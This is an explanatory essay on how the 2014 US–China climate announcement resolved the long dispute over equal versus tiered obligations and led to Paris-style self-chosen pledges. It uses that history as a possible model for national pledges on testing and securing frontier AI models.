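# The 2014 US–China climate announcement as a model for national AI safety pledges

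## The dispute over equal and tiered obligations

On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced national targets for greenhouse gas emissions after 2020. The two targets differed in kind, and each government had chosen its own. In December 2015 nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty that works the same way. Each country writes its own pledge, reports on it and accepts public assessment, and no penalty follows if it falls short. Diplomats call this system pledge and review, and the pledges nationally determined contributions (NDCs).

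Governments face a related problem with artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build most of the frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and a limit that binds only one country could give the other an advantage. One possible answer is a national AI safety pledge, in which a government publicly commits, in terms it chose, to how the most capable models under its jurisdiction will be tested, how developers will secure them and what developers will report. Whether the climate precedent supports that idea depends on the problem it solved, a dispute of more than twenty years over whether rich and developing countries should have the same duties.

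### Three ways to divide a duty

Two towns that drain their waste into one lake can illustrate three ways of assigning obligations. The older town has run factories for a century, and the younger one has just started building them. Under symmetric obligations, both towns have the same duty, such as cutting their waste by a fifth. Under tiered obligations, a treaty sorts the towns into fixed categories that determine their duties, so an "industrial" town must cut its waste by a fifth and a "developing" town has no limit. Under self-differentiation, the duties differ only because each town chose its own. The older town might promise to cut its waste by a quarter within ten years, and the younger one to stop its waste from growing within fifteen.

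Tiered obligations become outdated if a developing country outgrows a developed one, which is roughly what happened in the climate talks. Self-chosen pledges carry a different risk, since nothing ensures that together they will achieve the shared goal.

### The list in the climate convention

The climate regime began with tiered obligations. In the preamble to the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the United Nations (1992) noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that developing countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. Article 3 turned this into the principle that all parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should therefore take the lead. Negotiators shorten the phrase to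 CBDR.

CBDR does not specify how to differentiate between countries. Governments could have used income, past emissions, emissions per person or a sliding scale combining these, but they chose a list. Annex I of the convention lists the industrialised countries, which were the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) at the time, plus Russia and much of eastern Europe. Every party took on general duties, but only Annex I countries took on specific duties about their emissions, and a richer subset, Annex II, also had to provide money and technology. Under Article 4, developing countries' efforts would depend on that support and would take account of development and poverty eradication as their "first and overriding priorities".

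The drafters included no rule for adding a country to Annex I once it became rich, so a country joined the list only if it volunteered. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but both remained outside Annex I.

The first conference of the parties, in Berlin in 1995, hardened the split. Sweden's chief negotiator recalled in ecbi's *Process and Substance* that delegates adopted the Berlin Mandate in the early hours of 7 April. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, the mandate launched negotiations on quantified emission limits for Annex I countries, with target dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and ruled out new commitments for other countries. The US delegation accepted these terms.

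The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. Article 3 required Annex I countries to bring their combined emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012 (United Nations, 1997). Each country's allowance for the five years was a set percentage of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five. The American figure was 93 per cent, a cut of 7 per cent, as a March 2001 news report archived by Global Policy Forum noted. Article 10 restated general duties for all parties "without introducing any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I". China was not in Annex I, so it had no limit. It could also earn money from other countries' limits, because the clean development mechanism let Annex I countries count certified emission cuts from projects in developing countries towards their own targets.

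### The Senate's condition

During the talks that followed Berlin, members of the US Congress were already asking whether differentiated commitments would put the United States at a disadvantage in world markets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the Senate turned this concern into a condition. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), and more than sixty other senators from both parties cosponsored it. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows that the resolution passed 95–0, with five senators not voting.

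Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any agreement, at Kyoto or later, that set new emission commitments for Annex I countries unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". Nor should it sign any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. The resolution was not binding, since it only expressed the opinion of the Senate. But ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, and after a vote of 95 to 0 the White House had reason to expect that the Senate would reject a treaty that didn't meet these conditions.

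Byrd–Hagel called for new, specific and scheduled commitments from developing countries, but it did not say how large they should be, so it was not quite a demand for equal treatment. It accepted commitments to "limit" emissions, a weaker word than "reduce". On a plain reading, a ceiling on China's growth in emissions would have met the first part of the test. The Senate rejected the exemption for developing countries but left some room for commitments to differ, which mattered later.

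The Berlin Mandate excluded what the Senate required, so no text that kept to the mandate in 1997 could have passed the Senate. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. On 13 March 2001, Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, explained his opposition to the protocol in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001). He objected that it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would harm the American economy, and he cited the Senate's 95–0 vote in support. According to Coon's *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bush announced on 28 March that the United States would not implement the treaty.

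The exemption seems to have been only part of the reason for the refusal. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, a commentary from before the 2009 climate summit, attributes the refusal entirely to the breach of Byrd–Hagel and argues that any later agreement with the same flaw deserves the same fate. But Bush also gave cost as a reason, and the letter mentioned energy shortages and doubts about the science. The American target was also demanding. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database, puts US carbon dioxide emissions from fossil sources at 4,984 million tonnes in 1990. The target was 93 per cent of the 1990 level, or about 4,635 million tonnes a year, and in 2005 the country emitted 5,888 million, 27 per cent more than that. (Kyoto covered other gases as well, so this is only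 a rough guide.) A Kyoto Protocol with limits for China might well have failed in the Senate too.

### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials argued that equal duties would be unjust, rather than defending their exemption as a favour to the poor. Rich countries had caused the problem, they said, and a country's total emissions mean little unless divided by its population.

Premier Wen Jiabao made the historical case at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. In *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation* (Wen, 2009), he attributed 80 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions since the Industrial Revolution to developed countries. Developing countries had started to industrialise only a few decades earlier, and he described their emissions as mainly "survival emissions and international transfer emissions". Transfer emissions come from making goods for consumers in other countries.

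China's chief climate negotiator, Yu Qingtai, had made the argument from population at talks in Bangkok two months before. "Each person is entitled to his fair share of global atmospheric space," he said, according to *China comes out in public support of Indian idea in climate talks* (Gupta, 2009). The idea originated with India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh. Yu said China emitted four tonnes per person per year, a third of the level in developed countries. Four tonnes looks low, since EDGAR's total for 2005 already works out to almost five tonnes per person, but China's emissions per person were still lower than those of developed countries.

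Beijing could not accept equal percentage cuts from a common base year because they would have preserved a large gap in emissions per person. In 1990 the United States had about 250 million people and China about 1.14 billion. Using EDGAR's emissions figures, that works out to roughly 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per American and 2 per Chinese person. If both countries had cut emissions by 5 per cent and stayed there, the treaty would have locked in a per-person gap of more than nine to one.

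Western negotiators mostly did not address Yu's claim about fairness. On the same panel in Bangkok, Karl Falkenberg of the European Commission said that counting per person would give more people "a right to pollute". The US negotiator Jonathan Pershing said that cuts by every industrialised country together would not solve the problem unless the large developing countries also acted. He was right about the atmosphere, which responds to total emissions, but that does not answer the fairness claim. Pershing also proposed different obligations, under which emerging economies would have to commit to taking action and the United States would have to commit to the outcome.

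China's formal position at the time kept separate tiers of obligation for developed and developing countries. In *China's Position on the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009), the NDRC, the country's planning agency, demanded that developed countries be legally obliged to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, and suggested that they pay perhaps 0.5 to 1 per cent of their GDP each year into climate funds. Developing countries would take actions "initiated by themselves", in line with their own priorities and with foreign support. The idea that a country should choose its own contribution was therefore already part of the tiered position in 2009, but only for developing countries.

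### How emissions outgrew the list

The list dated from 1992, and the emissions behind it did not stand still. These are EDGAR's figures for carbon dioxide from fossil sources, with 2015 standing for the time of the Obama–Xi announcement:

| Year | China (million tonnes) | United States (million tonnes) | China as a share of the US total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 2,414 | 4,984 | 48% |
| 2005 | 6,236 | 5,888 | 106% |
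| 2015 | 10,750 | 5,133 | 209% |

China's share of world emissions rose from about 11 per cent to about 30 per cent over those 25 years, while the American share fell from 22 to 14. Gupta reported that officials at the time said China became the largest emitter in 2007, but according to EDGAR's revised data it had done so by 2005. Both dates are before Kyoto's limits took effect in 2008. From then on, the treaty limited a shrinking share of world emissions and set no limit for the largest emitter.

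China was the biggest anomaly, but there were others. South Korea, which had no Kyoto limit, emitted less than half as much as the United Kingdom in 1990. By 2015 it emitted 644 million tonnes, compared with the United Kingdom's 416 million.

The argument from population also weakened, but only partly. In 2015 China had nearly 1.4 billion people and emitted close to 8 tonnes per person, somewhat more than the roughly 7 tonnes of the European Union's present members. Americans still emitted about 16. The historical argument weakened least, because one or two decades of Chinese growth change a two-century total slowly. But it concerns what rich countries owe, and it does not justify using a list from 1992 to decide permanently who has an emissions target. *The Path to Paris* (2021), China-US Focus' account of the two countries' climate diplomacy, counts the rise in emissions among the factors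 that put Beijing at a disadvantage in the talks and pushed it towards a greener economy.

### Partial ways out, 2009 to 2013

By 2009 the two governments disagreed about how to structure the negotiations as well as what they should produce. China insisted on two tracks, one for Annex I countries and one for the rest, while the United States wanted a single agreement that also bound developing countries. The Copenhagen summit that December did not resolve the dispute. A group of leaders wrote a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, but the full conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

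The accord nonetheless let governments submit targets of their own choosing, rather than negotiate them as they had for Kyoto. The United States offered to cut emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent over the same period. Wen called this a voluntary action and said China had not linked it to any other country's target.

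A target for emissions per unit of GDP, called an intensity target, allows total emissions to grow. If the economy triples while intensity falls by 40 to 45 per cent, emissions still rise by 65 to 80 per cent. The pace was not new either, since Wen told the same audience that China's intensity had already fallen by 46 per cent between 1990 and 2005. The target was still a step for a country that would accept no limit under Kyoto, because it gave others a number they could check.

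Governments now chose the content of their pledges, but the accord still separated countries into tiers. Annex I countries entered economy-wide emission targets in its first appendix, and developing countries entered "mitigation actions" in its second.

Two years later, in Durban, the parties agreed to negotiate a new instrument by 2015 that would take effect from 2020 and be "applicable to all Parties". This broke with the Berlin Mandate. The decision also did not mention CBDR, which American negotiators counted as a gain. However, it placed the new agreement "under the Convention", so China and India could answer that the convention's principles still applied, along with Annex I. The agreement could apply to all parties without giving them all the same obligations. In 2012, a conference in Doha closed the separate Kyoto track by settling a second round of Kyoto targets, and China-US Focus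 judged that this strengthened the US negotiating position.

In Warsaw in November 2013, the parties agreed on compromise wording that invited all of them to prepare "intended nationally determined contributions". They were to submit these well before the Paris conference of 2015, by the end of March that year if they were ready. An earlier draft had used the word "commitments". China, India and other developing countries objected that commitments were for Annex I countries, so the delegates settled on "contributions" and added a clause that left their legal nature open.

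The Warsaw conference gave the talks a procedure for self-differentiation, with the same invitation to every country and no separate appendix for developing ones. But nobody yet knew whether China would offer a limit on its total emissions or another intensity target, or whether the two lists of countries would return in the treaty itself. A US president also had no assurance that the Senate would see China's contribution as anything more than the old exemption.

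### The same dispute over AI

*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), written after the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, compares US–China tension over AI with the dispute over the Kyoto Protocol. In Perlo's account, American politicians saw that accepting emission caps would hurt US competitiveness if China could keep fuelling its growth with coal. They have disputed China's claim to be a developing country ever since, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". An AI agreement with lighter duties for developing countries would face the same objection, because if China counted as one, its developers could keep advancing while American developers held back.

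In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that every country, regardless of size or strength, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. The initiative did not discuss a uniform limit on frontier models. But Wen's complaint at Copenhagen about rules that ignore how late a country started could easily apply to such a limit, especially while US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

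How justified each fear is depends on what "the same rule" means. Suppose the leading country trains its models with ten units of computing power and the follower with four. A rule that neither may exceed its present level treats both alike and preserves the gap, much as equal cuts from 1990 levels would have preserved the gap in emissions per person. A common ceiling of ten also treats both alike, but it lets the follower catch up while the leader stays at ten. Exempting the follower from the limit would let it overtake the leader.

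Perlo pointed out two weaknesses in the comparison. National security is a bigger factor in AI competition than it ever was in the dispute over China's status in the climate talks. And a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing resources, whereas India, Russia and Brazil all matter for emissions. This second difference makes a list like Annex I even harder to defend for AI. The Kyoto exemption covered well over a hundred countries, most of them small emitters, and China's inclusion seemed tolerable for a while. For frontier models, the exemption that mattered most would be China's, and the United States, its main competitor, would have to accept it.

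## The November 2014 announcement

By November 2013, when the Warsaw conference invited governments to write their own contributions, US and Chinese officials had been working together on climate for several months. John Kerry, the new US secretary of state, had gone to Beijing in April and started a Climate Change Working Group with Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat. The group ran joint projects in areas such as cleaner vehicles and electricity grids. In June, Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate. According to The Irrawaddy (2014), US officials took this as a sign that China might be open to more.

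### Nine months of secret talks

The idea of announcing targets together came from the staff of Todd Stern, the State Department's special envoy for climate change. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), a podcast interview, Stern recalled that Kerry called him in one day in January 2014 and asked what the two countries should do next. Someone on Stern's team proposed that the presidents announce their targets for Paris together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Stern liked the idea but doubted that the Chinese would want to be seen "walking down the aisle" with the United States, since they also had to consider their allies among developing countries.

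The fullest account of what followed is Jeff Goodell's *How a deal was sealed*, a Rolling Stone article that the South China Morning Post reprinted in December 2014. Goodell interviewed Stern and John Podesta, the White House counsellor who ran Obama's climate policy. In February, Stern phoned his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, a vice-chairman of the planning agency NDRC whom he had known since 2009. Kerry put the idea to Xi in Beijing a few days later. Podesta said the Chinese found it interesting but "were not eager to pursue it".

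Kerry's visit did produce a smaller agreement. In a joint statement on 15 February, the two governments said they would use the working group to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014). This gave officials a reason to discuss targets before either government had decided to announce any.

Obama wrote to Xi in March about many subjects, including North Korea and the South China Sea, and pressed for a climate agreement in which both countries made serious contributions after 2020. Xi was still noncommittal when they met in The Hague later that month, The Irrawaddy reported. The Americans also had to show that they could deliver a target of their own. A climate bill had failed in the Senate in 2010, so any US target would have to rest on regulation. In June the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power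 Plan, rules to cut power plant emissions to 30 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, which finally gave US negotiators a policy to cite.

In July, Podesta and Stern went to Beijing with Kerry for annual high-level talks. They spent a full day with Chinese officials working through what different levels of emission cuts would cost. Xie and the vice-premier, Zhang Gaoli, told them that a deal might be possible, but not before 2015. The Americans wanted it sooner, because an early announcement would give them more influence over the Paris talks. They didn't yet know what kind of target China might offer. Stern told Goodell that it could be a cap on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

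Obama sent a second, two-page letter in early September about what the Beijing visit could produce. Xi did not attend that month's UN climate summit in New York, which some outsiders took as a bad sign. He sent Zhang, who told the summit that China would set a target for the peak of its total carbon dioxide emissions "as soon as possible", according to The Nation's *Why Obama's Challenge to China on Climate Change Is Too Little*. In a private meeting, Zhang told Obama that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it around the time of the APEC summit.

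The Chinese did not offer numbers until the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern returned to Beijing. China would cap its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. "We wanted sooner than 2030," Podesta said, but the Chinese replied that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, had already cleared that year. The Americans worried that critics at home would call this a licence to pollute for 16 years. They noticed that China also had an internal goal of getting 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 and pressed the Chinese to include it. The Chinese hesitated to make the goal public. They also wanted wording about the different obligations of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept. Podesta and Stern flew home without a deal.

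Emails and phone calls continued for days. Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014) reports that the two sides were still negotiating as the crew readied Obama's plane, and that it became clear only shortly before take-off that they would announce the deal jointly. They settled the last details the day before the summit began. China agreed to publish the 20 per cent goal, to try to peak its emissions early and to describe the targets as part of a longer effort to decarbonise. In return, the text kept a distinction between the obligations of developed and developing countries. Obama and Xi discussed the deal over dinner and announced it the next day, 12 November, after nine months without a leak.

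### How far each side chose its own target

Xie told the Chinese magazine Caixin that each country had devised its targets independently and that they were not subject to negotiation, according to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change*, a digest of Chinese commentary. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who was on the US negotiating team, similarly said in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *US-China Climate Action After Paris Agreement* that the negotiators often returned to the principle that each country must determine its own commitment.

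Stern described a slightly stricter arrangement, in which both sides understood from the start that each had to be "adequately comfortable" with the other's proposal. The Americans would not have wanted Obama to stand beside Xi and endorse a poor Chinese target, and the Chinese had the same concern about the American target.

Podesta's story fits both descriptions. The Americans asked for an earlier peak and did not get one, but they did get a second target into the text and a promise to try to beat the first. On this evidence the talks changed what China published, and how firmly it put things, but left the year alone. Neither government could veto the other's number. It could only refuse to share the announcement, and with a summit a week away this was worth something. (The detailed testimony is mostly American, and Stern and Podesta had reason to stress what they had obtained, just as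 Xie had reason to stress that China had decided for itself.)

In Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), Sue Biniaz, the lead US climate lawyer at the time of the announcement, described the general design. A country works out what it can do at home and presents it, "but not for anybody's approval". In practice, though, there was a weak form of approval between Washington and Beijing in 2014, and it made the Chinese pledge somewhat stronger.

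### What the text contained

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) has eight numbered paragraphs. The first is a short opening on the two countries' "critical role", and the second deals with the Paris talks. The presidents committed to work together, and with other countries, towards an outcome "with legal force" that was "applicable to all Parties", phrases they took from the 2011 Durban decision. They also committed to an agreement that reflected the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), with a qualification that the two sides had fought over.

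The third paragraph of the announcement sets out the targets. The United States "intends to achieve" an economy-wide cut in its emissions of 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level in 2025, and to "make best efforts" to reach 28 per cent. China likewise "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and offers "best efforts" to reach the peak sooner. It also intends to raise the non-fossil share of its primary energy to around 20 per cent by 2030. This is a harder goal than 20 per cent of electricity, because primary energy includes the fuel for vehicles, heating and factories. Both countries also intend to increase their ambition over time.

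The verbs in the targets were deliberately weak. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a legal duty, and the word appears in none of the announcement's targets. The two countries instead "intend" to meet them, and a government that fails to do what it intended has not broken an obligation or gone back on its word. "Best efforts" adds a stretch goal, which a country could miss while still meeting its target. The firmest verbs in the document concern diplomacy. The presidents "will work together" on Paris, "are committed to" an ambitious agreement there and "resolved" to tackle the main obstacles over the coming year. Either government could hardly obstruct the Paris talks without going back on its word.

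The two governments could not have agreed on a binding text. Xie had told Stern that China would not consider binding targets until it had finished industrialising, according to RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), a hostile review of Stern's book on the Paris negotiations. The United States would not accept binding targets unless China did, and after the Byrd–Hagel resolution the Senate would have rejected them anyway. A statement of intentions did not need approval from Congress. But the review quotes Stern's judgement that by appearing together the presidents "tied the two sides' fortunes together and made success in Paris an imperative".

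In the fourth paragraph, the governments explain that they announced so early because they hoped to encourage other countries to put forward their own actions, preferably by the first quarter of 2015, in line with the Warsaw timetable. The next two paragraphs cover climate science and the economic benefits of acting, and the rest of the document is about practical cooperation.

The joint projects were more concrete than the targets. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, the two governments extended a joint clean energy research centre for five years, from 2016 to 2020, and added a research track on energy and water. They would contribute equal funding to a large project in China to store carbon dioxide underground. A related project would inject about a million tons of the gas a year into deep rock and bring up about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water. The governments also planned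 more work on phasing down HFCs, a summit of low-carbon cities and a US trade mission in April 2015. These measures would not change either country's emissions much, but they gave officials in both countries budgets and meeting dates that did not depend on whether either country met its target for 2025 or 2030.

### Two targets that cannot be compared directly

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
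| Gases | All greenhouse gases, minus what forests and land absorb | Carbon dioxide only |
| Base year | 2005 | None |
| Date | 2025 | Around 2030 |
| What the target sets | An absolute level: 72–74% of 2005 emissions | The year emissions peak, at any level |
| Best efforts | The full 28% cut | An earlier peak |
| Energy target | None | Around 20% non-fossil primary energy by 2030 |

China's target was a real change from its 2009 intensity target, because a peak target requires total emissions to stop growing at some point, however fast the economy expands. But the government did not say how high the peak would be. In an analysis that week, Busby (2014) quoted Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asked whether Chinese emissions would peak 10, 15 or 25 per cent above their current level.

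China's target did not set a level for its emissions peak, which left open an amount about as large as the entire American cut. China emitted 10,750 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015, according to EDGAR. A peak 25 per cent above that level would be about 1,600 million tonnes a year higher than a peak 10 per cent above it. The United States emitted 5,888 million tonnes in 2005, so a cut of 26 to 28 per cent would be between 1,530 and 1,650 million tonnes. This comparison is rough because the US target also covered other gases.

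The American target is easier to assess. The White House said it would double the pace of reductions, from 1.2 per cent a year over 2005–2020 to between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent over 2020–2025. These rates follow if emissions fell 17 per cent between 2005 and 2020, as Obama had pledged at Copenhagen. They would then have to fall from 83 per cent of the 2005 level to between 72 and 74 per cent by 2025. According to Stern, a 28 per cent cut would put the country on a straight line towards an 80 per cent cut by 2050.

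The two targets were easier to announce together because they had no common scale. If both countries had promised a percentage cut from the same base year, everyone would have compared the two numbers, and the government with the larger one would have had to justify the difference at home. Stern had thought since 2009 that the two countries' pledges should differ in kind. He said a mature economy could reduce its emissions outright, whereas a country growing at 9 or 10 per cent a year could only reduce them relative to where they would otherwise have gone, which "can be just as hard". The drawback was that nobody could show that the two efforts were equally hard, and critics in each country could conclude that their own was doing more.

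### The origin of "different national circumstances"

The presidents repeated the convention's phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances". The addition came out of the dispute late in the talks, when China wanted the text to distinguish developed from developing countries and the United States refused any version that led back to the fixed lists of 1992.

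Negotiators could accept the new wording because it preserves the idea that countries owe different amounts, which China needed, but ties the difference to each country's circumstances, which change over time. *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, 2015) suggested that the wording could make a country's responsibilities evolve along with its circumstances. Other governments could tell South Korea, for example, that its circumstances had changed since 1992 and ask it to do more.

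The words do not specify who judges a country's circumstances or how much a change in them should matter. Self-chosen targets partly filled this gap, because each government would judge its own circumstances when it wrote its pledge. Biniaz said the US team expected nationally determined targets to solve the problem of differentiation for the same reason: "if everybody can design their own target, you don't need categories".

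Both governments could present the sentence as a success. Experts at China's National Centre for Climate Strategy and International Cooperation (NCSC), a government think-tank, called the acceptance of CBDR and "respective capabilities" a huge gain for China. Their view was reasonable, since American negotiators had been pleased to keep CBDR out of the Durban decision three years earlier. Stern valued the six new words. When negotiators put them into the UN text at Lima a month later, he told reporters that the joint announcement had provided the solution, according to King's *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal*.

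Some campaigners on the left thought that the Americans had gained more from the exchange. Common Dreams' *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (2015) described the formula as a face-saving way for developing countries to retreat from their demand that rich countries carry the burden. This seems broadly right about the direction of the change, since China kept its principle but the principle was no longer clearly tied to a list that exempted it.

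### What each leader gained at home

Obama's party had lost the midterm elections a week earlier, and Republicans were about to control both houses of Congress. The announcement let Obama act without Congress. It also weakened the best argument against his power plant rules, that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing. Gallagher said some people had called the earlier relationship a "suicide pact", in which each country used the other as an excuse for inaction. Busby expected the Chinese pledge to make that excuse harder to use, but he thought Republicans might "not take yes for an answer", because climate had become a marker of party identity.

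Xi's reasons had more to do with air pollution and coal. Goodell cited a study that linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Most of the smog came from burning coal, so a climate policy that cut coal use would also reduce smog. Xie told Caixin that domestic pressure mattered more than foreign demands. He cited public anger about smog and the need to restructure an economy that he thought relied too heavily on natural resources. An international target could help the government push that restructuring through.

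Inside Energy & Environment, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, compared how newspapers in the two countries covered the announcement the next day. All the large American papers they looked at made it a lead story. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, led with the presidents' talks in general and a "new pattern of major power relations", and put the emissions targets in a separate story on page 2. The lawyers concluded that in China the deal mattered mainly because it showed the country's standing as an equal of the United States.

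### "Nothing at all for 16 years"

Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky senator about to become majority leader, objected the same day. He told reporters that the agreement "requires the Chinese to do nothing at all for 16 years", while US regulations were "creating havoc" in his state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McConnell 'distressed' at U.S.-China climate pact, signaling fight* (2014). Conservative commentators agreed. One Fox presenter summed up the deal as "We cut; they don't", as quoted in Physics Today's *Critics denounce China climate pact as lopsided, suicidal, and a charade*.

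Jacobson (2014) asked several academics about McConnell's claim for the PolitiFact fact-check *Mitch McConnell says U.S.-China climate deal means China won't have to do*. Jonathan Nash, a law professor at Emory University, granted that China could in theory meet its peak target by shutting down many plants on the last day of 2029. Others replied that no government would run its economy that way. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton said Chinese emissions were rising so fast that there was "absolutely no way" they could peak in 2030 without slowing down earlier.

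The energy target is a better answer to McConnell, since a country cannot build a fifth of its energy supply quickly. The White House estimated that China would need another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030. Over 16 years, this is 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, or about one large nuclear reactor's worth every week. The White House added that the total was more than the capacity of all China's existing coal plants and close to the total generating capacity of the United States. That comparison slightly overstates the pledge, because wind and solar farms produce less electricity per gigawatt than coal plants do. But even if China needed only half the estimated capacity, it would have had to start building straight away.

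McConnell was mistaken about how much China would have to do to meet its target, but he had a case that China was not obliged to meet it. His office pointed out that the targets were only intentions, and cited Robert Manning of the Atlantic Council, who noted that the deal had no benchmarks for progress and no penalties. The American target was no more binding, and McConnell was promising to obstruct it.

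### Whether the targets were new

His office also argued that China may have been planning all this anyway. Jacobson found some support for this in a Reuters report that the 2030 date was in line with forecasts by several state-backed Chinese think-tanks. Damien Ma of the Paulson Institute thought the 20 per cent energy share was probably "baked in" too, since China already planned to reach 11.4 per cent by 2015.

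Xie's own account supports the critics on the peak date. Chinese think-tanks had estimated a peak between 2025 and 2035, or 2040 at worst if the government took no special measures. The government combined these studies and settled on 2030, which was in the middle of what the modellers expected. The White House predicted that China would peak before 2030. Gallagher later called 2030 a conservative target, which the Chinese chose because they wanted to be sure of meeting it.

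The charge is weaker for the United States. The White House said the cuts were achievable "under existing law", but this meant only that Congress did not have to pass a new law. The administration still had to write new regulations and defend them in court. Busby noted that US emissions were about 10 per cent below the 2005 level, had risen in the previous year, and could not reach the new target without further measures.

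Even if China's peak target did little to change its expected emissions, the announcement turned an internal forecast into a public commitment by the president, with a date that other governments could check. China had never named a peak year before. The Americans had to push for the 20 per cent goal to be published, which suggests that Chinese officials saw some disadvantage in publishing it.

Environmental groups complained instead that the targets were too weak. John Sauven of Greenpeace said that they were not yet as ambitious as scientists thought necessary, according to Fortune's *U.S., China put on rare show of unity over carbon emissions* (2014), and the International Energy Agency still expected world carbon dioxide emissions to grow until 2040. Goodell also wrote that the targets came nowhere near putting the world on track to limit warming to 2 degrees, and that negotiators on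 both sides knew this but were counting on the deal to influence other countries. Jairam Ramesh, a former climate negotiator for India, thought it would, because China had until then put most of the responsibility on the United States and Europe, and its pledge now set a higher standard for other nations.

Common Dreams objected to the method, arguing that the two governments had ended any hope of mandatory cuts at Paris by setting voluntary targets in private. Biniaz has since answered criticism of this kind by saying that the European Union would have joined a treaty with binding, negotiated targets, but the United States and China would not have.

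### How Chinese experts read the deal

Chinese commentators were much more united than American ones, and they cared less about the numbers. The NCSC experts wrote that the nature and direction of cooperation were "more important than data and precise dates", since a boat on the right course can always speed up later. They called the announcement a decision of political strategy, not a technical one, and expected it to reassure developing countries that the UN talks could produce a fair result. Tang Xinhua, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in June 2015 that climate had become the basis of a new kind of great-power relationship because the two countries found it so hard to cooperate on security.

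Opinions varied more on the targets themselves. Some Chinese experts thought the commitments would be difficult to fulfil. Xie considered them ambitious but attainable. He presented the word "around" in "around 2030" as a sign of seriousness, because the government did not want to promise something it could not deliver. He also said that the commitments would go into the next two five-year plans and so become legally binding within China. Podesta gave the same reason for trusting the Chinese pledge.

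The NCSC experts had more doubts about the American target. They thought it ambitious but expected opposition in Congress to make it hard to meet, even with help from companies and individual states. Some American observers agreed. David Victor, a professor of international relations at the University of California, San Diego, told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was a US climate agreement or only an Obama one.

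## From the announcement to the Paris Agreement

Less than three weeks after Obama and Xi spoke in Beijing, governments met in Lima, Peru, for their last annual climate conference before Paris. They had to draft the new treaty and decide what information countries should submit with their pledges. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *COP 20 Lima* (2014), the meeting began with a sense of momentum, partly because of the joint announcement and the nearly $10 billion promised to the Green Climate Fund, a new UN fund for developing countries.

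### The formula in Lima

The old dispute came back within days. King reported that the G77, a bloc of 133 developing countries, wanted the countries that had counted as rich in 1992 to take on commitments first, and that the United States and the European Union rejected this demand. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a smaller group that included China, insisted that the new agreement respect the division between Annex I countries and all others, according to Third World Network's *Lima Update No. 26* (2014).

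China's negotiating position had hardly changed since the announcement. The Diplomat (2014) reported that Chinese delegates backed India's calls for more references to differentiation and wanted to delete a passage suggesting that some developing countries could help to cut emissions. Chinese officials even suggested publicly that the American target, which Obama had announced alongside Xi a month earlier, could be higher.

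Many developing countries refused to approve the draft because it did not mention CBDR, which they considered non-negotiable, according to Beijing Review's *Looking Back at Xi's Diplomacy* (2014). On Saturday 13 December, a day after the conference was due to end, Stern and Xie met and proposed the sentence their presidents had agreed on in November. The final decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session*, commits governments to an agreement that reflects CBDR "in light of different national circumstances".

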